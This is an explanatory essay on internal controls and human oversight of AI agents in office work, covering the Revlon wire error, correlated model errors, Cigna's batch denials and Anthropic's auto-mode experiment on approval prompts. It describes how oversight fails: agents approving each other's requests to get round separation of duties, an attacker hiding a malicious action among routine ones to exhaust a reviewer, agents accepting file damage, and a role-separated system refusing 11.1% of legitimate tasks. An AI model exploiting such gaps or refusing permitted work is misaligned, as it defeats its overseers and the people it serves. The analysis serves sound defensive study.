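Citibank made an error of this kind on 11 August 2020. It administered a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That day it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal. The findings of fact in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the 2021 judgment of a federal court in New York, describe how this happened.

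A few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a different one. Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, had no simple way to handle this. The easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and then direct the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Flexcube sent payments out by default, so an employee had to follow the bank's manual and enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL.

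Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure for such transactions. One employee (the maker) entered the payment, another (the checker) verified it, and a senior manager in Delaware (the approver) signed off last. All three believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

The maker therefore filled in only that field and told the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker looked at the entry, agreed, and passed the same message to the approver, who wrote back, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

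As the checker completed the transaction, Flexcube gave one more chance to stop it by warning that funds would leave the bank and requiring confirmation. The warning didn't include the amount, and $7.8 million in interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the checker clicked "yes". The maker later gathered screenshots that listed both the interest and the $894 million under "Amount Paid", but still saw nothing odd, because "paid" could also mean paid into the wash account.

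On paper this was a strong control. Three people had to agree before the money moved, and one of them was a senior manager in a different country from the maker's employer. They might well have caught a wrong account number or an extra zero. But all three held the same mistaken belief, so their errors were effectively perfectly correlated, and a fourth approver who shared that belief would have added nothing. Their messages to one another may have made things worse, because each reviewer received the previous person's conclusion along with the work.

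The checker found the mistake at about nine the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. The same person had clicked "yes" the evening before and still misunderstood the software in the same way. The team's first theory was that Flexcube had malfunctioned. But the checker was now looking at the money that had gone, rather than comparing the entry on the screen with a belief about what that entry would do.

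That suggests a simpler remedy than adding approvers, which is to compare each payment with the amount the bank meant to send. Citibank had already prepared notices telling each lender how much to expect. One lender's notice listed $29,544.59, but the bank sent that lender $3,411,436.99. Anyone who compared the notices with the outgoing wires before releasing the wires would have seen the problem without knowing anything about the three fields. The district court let the lenders that refused to return roughly $500 million keep it, but the Second Circuit set that judgment aside in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

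### When one agent holds several roles

Segregation of duties can fail before anyone checks an agent's work, because the agent can be given conflicting permissions one at a time. Suppose a company lets its invoice agent enter bills in the accounting system. A few months later, someone connects the agent to the approvals tool so that it can clear small purchases while the manager is away. Then treasury gives it access to the bank's website to look up payment references, and the only login available can also make payments. Each step saves time, but together they let the agent enter, approve and pay an invoice on its own.

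A static rule inside the accounting system may never detect that an agent's role there conflicts with its access at the bank. The rule checks only the accounting system's own roles, and the agent holds just one of them. People also accumulate access when they change jobs, but companies deliberately connect agents to many systems to make them useful. To apply the rule properly, a company needs one list of every system an agent can reach, and it must use that list to limit the agent's access rights.

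Dynamic rules have a different problem, which is deciding who counts as somebody else. Accounting software normally compares logins, which works reasonably well for employees because one login usually means one person. But a company can give separate logins to two copies of the same model, with the same instructions, under the same employee's direction. If a clerk tells one agent to enter an invoice and another to approve it, the log will show two parties, although one person made both decisions.

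Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes an industry analysis: a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". The natural fix is to record whom each agent acts for and apply the rule to that person as well. A clerk who requests a payment then can't also approve it, however many agents pass the request along. This is harder when an agent starts work without an employee's request, for example because an email arrived.

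Separating roles can be useful even when none of them adds a new human judgement. In a benchmark of 313 cases, Jing found that dividing planning, permission, execution and audit among separate roles outside the model led to far fewer harmful actions than letting the agent act directly. However, the system with separate roles also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

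Suppose the company has sorted out the logins, and one agent prepares invoices while another, directed by a different person, checks them. The formula for two checkers then applies, and the value of the second agent's check depends on whether both agents would miss the same errors.

Language models tend to fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Often a large share of the models chose the same wrong answer, far more than random guessing would produce.

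*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of models. Some made similar errors because one was built from another. But one pair, from Google and Writer, had no publicly stated connection and gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure across all pairs on the same leaderboard was about 60%, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a company that buys two excellent models from different vendors may get less variety than it expects.

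These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. The formula requires a different quantity, how much more often they fail together than chance would predict, so the rates can't be used in it directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that quantity. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

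The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. If two invoice checkers each missed 10% of errors and their misses were that correlated, about 4.5% of invoice errors would get past both, compared with 1% for independent checkers. Kohli converted the correlation into a number of "effective" votes using a standard formula from survey statistics: the number of judges *k*, divided by 1 + (k − 1) × the average correlation. Nine judges give 2.18 effective votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above about 2.6.

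All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. On two other sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli used disagreement among the human labellers to check whether some items were hard for everyone, but this difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap.

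There are good reasons not to apply 0.391 directly to invoices. Judging whether one sentence implies another often requires interpretation, unlike counting the chairs in a warehouse. Newer models have also overtaken those on the panel, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People aren't independent either. Kohli's human labellers provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Still, the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors gives little reason to expect progress alone to solve the problem.

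Using a different type of software for the second check may not make it independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, on scoring work against written criteria, and found that the two kinds also made correlated errors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when their instructions warned them about its known weaknesses. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and conventions that the written criteria never stated, but its data can't separate them.

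Unstated conventions matter a good deal in office work. The agent in *TRACE* passed a $45,000 invoice without procurement review because its written procedure was out of date. A second agent from another vendor, working from the same procedure, would very likely have passed it too, because changing the model does not correct the procedure.

### Letting one model check another

COSO's guidance suggests that companies could have independent AI models cross-check one another. The suggestion is sensible within limits, and the best test of something similar found a benefit. Song used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), all written by one model, with 150 errors planted across them. Some reviews came from the same model in a fresh session, and others from models by different developers.

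Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the original model and one by a top model from another developer found 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less in what they caught. But two reviews by the other top model did about as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from mixing models or from using a better reviewer. A cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model checking its own work.

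Even the mixed pair left 43.3% of the planted errors unfound. Simply starting a fresh session also gave no significant improvement over having the model review its work in the same conversation. This is awkward for companies that create a "reviewer agent" by giving a new name and a new set of instructions to the model that did the work. (The comparison with the same conversation is the weaker part of the study, because Song could not confirm where some of those records came from and left one run out.)

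A company should measure whether its two models are "independent" in COSO's sense. It could collect a few hundred past invoices with known errors, add some planted ones, and have each model check them separately. If each model misses 10% of the errors, independent models would both miss about 1%. If both miss 5% or 6%, the second model catches roughly half as many of the first model's misses as the flow chart implies. The test should include expensive errors, such as altered bank details and misread procedures, because a test made up of typing slips could overstate how much the second model helps. With only 100 errors, a difference of one or two joint misses might be luck.

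The Revlon case suggests that changing what the checker looks at is more useful than changing the model. The checker at Citibank found the error alone, overnight, with better evidence. Suppose one agent compares an invoice with the order, and a second agent checks only whether the first agent's summary sounds right. The second agent has almost no chance of finding the missing chairs. It would do better to start from the warehouse's count and calculate the amount due without seeing the first agent's figure. Two copies of the same model could work this way, and they might catch more errors than two different models that read the same summary, though no published measurement settles this for invoices.

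A second model is still not equivalent to a second person. A manager has usually met the supplier, or remembers that the office already has too many chairs. An agent has this information only if somebody has recorded it where the agent can find it. But a second model costs little to run and isn't subject to fatigue by the 200th invoice, so it can reasonably do the first check and send disagreements to a person. When both models agree, the company should decide how far to trust them based on how often both missed the same problem in the company's own test.

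### A worker with no job to lose

Deterrence is harder to replace, although some of it may not need replacing. In ACFE's survey, 39% of the perpetrators were living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. An invoice agent has no personal finances, so it lacks the ordinary motive for stealing from an employer, but it also lacks the ordinary fear of punishment. That fear never did much to prevent honest mistakes. All three people at Citibank presumably wanted to keep their jobs, and they still made a mistake.

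Random audits lose their deterrent effect when an agent does the work. A clerk who knows that auditors open 5% of invoices at random has a reason to be honest about the other 95%, so ACFE's checklist advises organisations to publicise their surprise audits. Auditing an agent helps only if the audit finds errors and the company then fixes them. Agents often repeat a mistake, though, which partly makes up for the lost deterrence because repeated mistakes are easier to find by sampling. If an agent makes the same error on 40 invoices a month, a random 5% sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

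Replacing employees with AI agents also removes colleagues who might refuse to take part in a fraud, which is the more serious loss. An executive who wants the company to pay an invented supplier normally needs a clerk to enter the invoice and a manager to approve it, and either of them might refuse or call the hotline. ACFE found that tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and that more than half of those tips came from employees. The median loss was $475,000 for frauds by executives, compared with $50,000 for those by ordinary employees.

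If agents do the entering and approving, the executive may only need to change their instructions, without persuading anyone. Some agents might refuse a suspicious instruction or report it, and a company can test whether its own do, but it can't assume they will behave like a nervous colleague. Removing people from a process also removes the informal conversations in which they would have questioned the new supplier.

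The threat of punishment therefore has to apply to the people who can be deterred by it. Dagstuhl's process-management manifesto left open what should motivate agents, but a company can decide which employees will answer for them without settling that question. The employees who choose the agent's instructions, give it access to the bank and can change both still face the usual consequences at work. For the same reason, the rule Clark and Wilson made for programmers in 1987 probably matters more now than their rules for clerks. Whoever writes the payment agent's instructions should not be able to send invoices through it, and any change to those instructions should need approval from a second person who has read them.

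## Approval checkpoints: whether reviewers notice harmful actions

A log can show that a second person approved a change, but not that the person read it. Approving something without examining it is called *rubber-stamping*, and office workers did it long before AI agents existed. Sometimes a company causes it by giving reviewers no time to read the requests. Reviewers who do read a harmful request also sometimes fail to see what is wrong with it.

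### Cigna's batches of denials

Many US states require a health insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used an algorithm called PXDX to check claims for cheap, routine tests. The algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests Cigna accepted for each illness and marked mismatches for denial. A company doctor then signed off the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

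Cigna's doctors spent a total of 100 hours reviewing 300,000 claim files, an average of 1.2 seconds each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Reading each file for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours.

One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found the deficiency, but Cigna wrote that the test was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The doctor who signed the original denial had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

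Former Cigna executives said that processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so the company had often just paid the claims. Having doctors sign denials in batches made it worthwhile to refuse them. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million. Ben Green's worry about nominal reviewers applies here, because the doctor's signature may have allowed a process that Cigna could not otherwise have justified. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors would rarely have learned about their mistakes.

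Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

No court has settled the matter, but in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of a patients' lawsuit against Cigna continue. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the algorithm. Drozd rejected this, ruling that such a promise can't be read to let an algorithm decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button". He added that at 1.2 seconds per request, a doctor "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

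The word "allegedly" matters because a court at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' account is true. Drozd also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits and found that PXDX had played no part in the denials for three of the six plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and that trial was set for 30 November 2027.

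### 711 warnings in one window

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who reportedly had nothing in front of them to notice, a trader at Citigroup's London business had plenty. On 2 May 2022, less than two years after Citibank's Revlon payment, the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for number of units. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of two British regulators that investigated, explains in its *Final Notice* (2024) that this created a $444 billion order spread across 349 stocks.

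The trader did check the order, but looked only at the field that should have shown its value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader expected.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

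The total had fallen from $444 billion because some of the alerts also blocked trades. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes a *soft block*, which a trader can override, from a *hard block*, which stops the trade and can't be overridden. Sixty-five of the 711 alerts were hard blocks, and they had removed $248 billion even though the trader hadn't noticed the mistake. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of such orders since 2013, and the Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Instead, the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe and lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it almost £62 million.

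The people monitoring the trades didn't help much either. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about very large orders and didn't escalate them. It was busy trying to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and its warning email went out 20 minutes after the order had been cancelled. The trader found the error on a separate screen that showed the desk's overall risk. The checker in the Revlon case had also missed a warning and then found the mistake by looking at different evidence.

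The windows were much like the requests that an AI agent sends to its user. They interrupted someone who was trying to finish something else, and one click dismissed them. But the trader was confirming their own order rather than approving someone else's.

### One dangerous command per session

Almost anyone might skip a list of 711 warnings, so a fairer test would show people one dangerous request at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such a test. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a separate AI check on each action) decides what may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

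A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded what each tester did, and the classifier judged the same commands.

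The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A reviewer who spends 96 seconds on each request would reach the 50th after 80 minutes.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, which accounts for little of the overall failure. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83 out of every 100 dangerous commands. If a company could keep all its reviewers as alert as they were at the start, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 17%. Breaks and shorter shifts are worth having, but they would leave most of the problem unsolved.

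*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Some who missed a defect had run generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others had misread evidence of it. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one user of AI tools said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

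A dangerous command in a permission prompt is hard to notice, like a silent defect, because the prompt looks the same as the harmless ones before it. People also miss attacks outside programming. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had turned against them, in settings that included recruitment and healthcare, and only 8.6% noticed the attack.

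### Why people reject plans but not requests

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. By itself, this rate is little evidence of whether they notice harmful actions, since most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. It also doesn't show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

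In Anthropic's data, users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do.

Users can say no when they are given something they can judge, such as a plan. They can compare its purpose with what they wanted, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent has barely started. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who oversaw agents in at least four ways. They planned together with the agent, set limits beforehand, watched it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards.

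The 39% is not a detection rate, because the experiment planted no dangerous plans and a user might reject a safe plan for taking too long or solving the wrong problem. Approving a good plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will take good steps, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

An invoice agent could ask a manager to approve a single plan to pay 40 invoices, query two and change one supplier's bank details, instead of sending 43 separate prompts. The change of bank details would stand out in the plan, but the manager might well miss it if it came as the 31st prompt of the morning.

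### What a person adds to the classifier

Companies might have both a person and a classifier check every action. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked six more commands than using the classifier alone.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
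|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, or 13.6%. The correlation between the two sets of misses is roughly 0.09. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of different language models, so by that standard a person and a classifier complement each other very well.

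Adding a person to the classifier hardly helps. The share of dangerous commands that get through falls only from 11.0% with the classifier alone to 10.4% with both. Even if the person's misses were completely independent of the classifier's, 9.5% would still get through, because the testers miss 86% of dangerous commands.

Independence therefore matters only if the second checker is reasonably good. An independent reviewer who caught half of the dangerous commands would cut the share that gets through from 11% to 5.5%. A company that adds human approval to an automated check should measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous commands before it relies on them as a second check.

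### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic has an interest in the result. Users dislike approval prompts, and the company reports that business users who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (bundles of code changes offered for review). This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic chose what to test, and the results support a product change it announced with them.

The testers also had no stake in the code, so they lost nothing if they approved the deletion of a database. Developers working on their own projects would have more to lose and would know better which files matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made the task easier than real work. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Still, having a stake would need to raise the catch rate more than sixfold to match the classifier's.

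The fall from 17% to 5% also warrants some caution, because Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. Testers who saw it after 50 other prompts may have differed from those who saw it early, for instance by working faster.

The classifier's 89% applies to this set of commands and may not hold for others. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic conceded there that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. In its August article, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

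These positions are compatible because the experiment measured typical reviewers, and a careful one may do far better. But most companies don't know whether their reviewers are typical or careful.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

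Users chose their mode rather than being assigned one at random, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have kept it away from risky systems. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Auto mode may well be safer, but this comparison can't establish that.

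The finding about people has better support. Dissanayake's group and Li's group, which had no auto mode to promote, also found that participants missed most problems that were not obvious.

### Reading fewer requests

If reviewers catch so few harmful requests, a company can at least stop wasting their time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are harmful. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones will stop an average of 0.68 harmful requests.

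Now suppose a filter picks out the 50 most suspicious requests, including four of the five harmful ones, and the reviewer reads only those 50. Because she reads so few, we can assume she catches 17% of the harmful ones, the rate for people early in a session. She then stops 17% of four, or 0.68, the same result as before with a twentieth of the work.

| Arrangement | Requests a person reads | Harmful requests stopped, out of 5 |
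|---|---|---|
| A person decides on everything | 1,000 | 0.68 |
| A filter picks 50 and a person decides on those | 50 | 0.68 |
| The filter blocks the same 50 outright | 0 | 4 |

In the last row, the filter flagged 50 requests, including four of the five harmful ones, and the reviewer then approved about 3.3 of those four. This is a problem for anyone who wants a person to have the final say. Blocking all 50 would have stopped the four harmful requests, but also 46 harmless ones, which in an accounts department would leave suppliers unpaid. Someone therefore has to review them, and if that person approves requests without checking them properly, most of the harmful ones the filter caught will go through.

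The time saved is therefore useful mainly because the reviewer can spend it checking the remaining requests more carefully. If she used to spend ten seconds on each of the 1,000 requests, she can now spend more than three minutes on each of the 50, enough to open the warehouse receipt or phone the supplier. She also has more reason to check, because one request in 12 or 13 is harmful, compared with one in 200 before. If this raised her catch rate on this shorter list to 50%, she would stop two of the five harmful requests. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether it would, because nobody in it had such a short list or so much time.

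The fifth harmful request is among the 950 that nobody reads. A company that relies on a filter also needs to check a sample of those requests to learn what the filter misses.

### A simulation of the tired reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the trade-off in how many requests the filter should pass on. Passing on more requests lets fewer dangerous actions run unchecked, but passing on too many wears out the reviewer.

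Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, with 42 marked as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 to be blocked. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each action a risk score. Actions that reach a threshold go to a reviewer and the rest run automatically, so lowering the threshold gives the reviewer more actions to check.

The simulated reviewer is perfect at first and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance that she judges a dangerous action correctly is:

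**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

*C* is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before her attention starts to slip. Each review beyond that lowers her detection rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches all harmful actions up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never sends it to a reviewer or because a tired reviewer approves it. Turan added both kinds of failure together and found that the safest setting always sent only some of the actions to the reviewer.

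| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to pass on | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 actions and a guard sends her 88% of routine actions. After 50 routine actions, she has reviewed 44, which is 19 over her capacity, and the malicious action has roughly a 40% chance of getting through. A guard that sends her only 26% keeps her within capacity until the attacker has submitted about 100. But this only delays the attack, because both guards do equally badly at around 250 routine actions.

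The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan says the result follows from assuming that a reviewer tires in this way. The model also overstates how well reviewers perform at the start. Its fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that people get worse as they review more, but not the specific curve Turan assumes.

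The percentages in the table shouldn't guide anyone's settings. Two thirds of Turan's actions (83 of the 125) needed approval or blocking, so it is unsurprising that the best guard passes on about two thirds. In a company where five requests in 1,000 are harmful, nearly everything a guard passes on is a harmless request that uses up reviewers' attention, so the best share would presumably be much lower. Even there, each extra request takes attention from the others in the queue, so a manager who adds an approval step "just to be safe" may be making the existing approvals worse.

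### Does overseeing erode the overseer's skill?

Turan's reviewer gets tired, but a real reviewer can recover from fatigue overnight. Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower decline that sleep doesn't fix. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because reviewers who approve an agent's work gradually lose the skills needed to judge it.

The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to handle the unusual cases, which are the hardest. In accounts payable, for example, a clerk who has matched invoices by hand for ten years knows what an odd one looks like. She may be less sure after three years of approving an agent's matches, and a successor who has never matched an invoice without the agent may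 not know at all.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents without anyone intending it, because developers often train and evaluate their systems on signs of users' approval. If tired or deskilled people approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder.

The paper responds to three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas a person has to authorise an agent's actions while the work is under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that using an explanation takes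 the skills people are losing, and that no screen design fixes an exhausting workload. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval can't produce such agents if the approvals are careless.

The reply about adaptation is the least convincing. Much of the evidence for lost skills comes from people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, rather than from people who approved an agent's actions for months. Anthropic's experiment doesn't provide that evidence either, because ordinary tiredness could explain a decline within one session. The argument is plausible and matches long experience with other kinds of automation, but the size of the effect on people who approve agents' work is unknown.

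A stronger version of the last objection doesn't depend on perfect agents. If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, a company might accept that its reviewers are losing their skills and rely on the classifier. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for anything that needs no human judgement. But someone who understands the work still has to decide what the classifier should block and notice when it is wrong.

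Several of their remedies are easy to try. Reviewers can regularly do the task without the agent, rotate between jobs and take enforced breaks. They can also write down their own answer, such as the amount due for 90 chairs, before seeing the agent's. The company can make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work, and can drop targets for the number of requests cleared, like those in Cigna's monthly scorecards.

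Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic's vendor did. This may be the most useful remedy, because it also measures how often reviewers miss errors. A company could put a false invoice into the queue every week or so, with a safeguard that stops any payment if the manager approves it. The company would soon have its own catch rate, measured on reviewers who do have a stake in the work. If it continued for a year or two and compared reviewers who still match some invoices by hand with those who no longer do, it could also see whether reviewers' skills were fading.

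Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance. Managers may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews, which would give staff a reason to learn what the planted invoices look like. The tests would then measure only how well staff spot planted invoices.

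## Approval checkpoints: what an approval covers and whether it takes effect

Planting an invoice with a deliberate error tests whether a reviewer notices errors on her screen. Even a reviewer who catches every one can fail to protect the company, because the screen may not show what the agent is about to do, or the software may not carry out her decision.

### Commands that hide their effects

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or of flaws that would let them do so. User review played a part in 105 of these. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the permission prompt showed a command whose effect the user couldn't read from it. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

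One of those prompts was a request to run "python3 setup.py". Approving that command lets the agent run whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. The prompt didn't show those instructions, so the reviewer saw only what looked like a routine installation.

Other approval prompts show too much. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a single word in a file. Codex asked the user to approve a dense script that would check whether the file existed, change "hello" to "replaced", and then search the file for both words. A description of the change would have been much shorter than the script.

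The 31 reports are evidence of how an approval can fail, but we can't tell from them how often prompts are this unhelpful. People post about disasters far more than about approvals that went fine, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses without any demonstrated harm.

Zhong and colleagues propose holding back a command's effects until someone has seen and accepted them. They built a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area, so the original files stay intact while the user reviews a list of what the agent changed, renamed or deleted. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. In eight tasks, the agent noticed the damage after seeing the list and reversed it by itself. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the job. For instance, one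 deployment script copied the source files elsewhere and deleted the originals.

The damage in those three tasks was still pending a user's decision, but no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a user would have caught the damage. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it, and the success rate was about the same.

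Accounting software can work this way for ledger entries. An invoice agent can prepare them as drafts, and the manager can see which balances would change before she accepts them. But a payment needs approval before it is sent, because the company can't hold back money that has already left the bank. Zhong and colleagues make a similar exception for secrets. Their filesystem can prompt the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak.

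### Better displays and more confident reviewers

The manager also needs some idea of how the agent arrived at its request, such as where it got the figure of 100 chairs. Agents often provide an *action trace*, a list of their steps with explanations and sometimes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find errors in these traces. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the work of an agent that browses the web.

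In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate. Participants found the traces long and repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

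The next study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a *specification*, which listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. But several participants explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did badly. An invoice agent can take the reasonable steps of consulting the order, the receipt and the invoice, and still misread the receipt.

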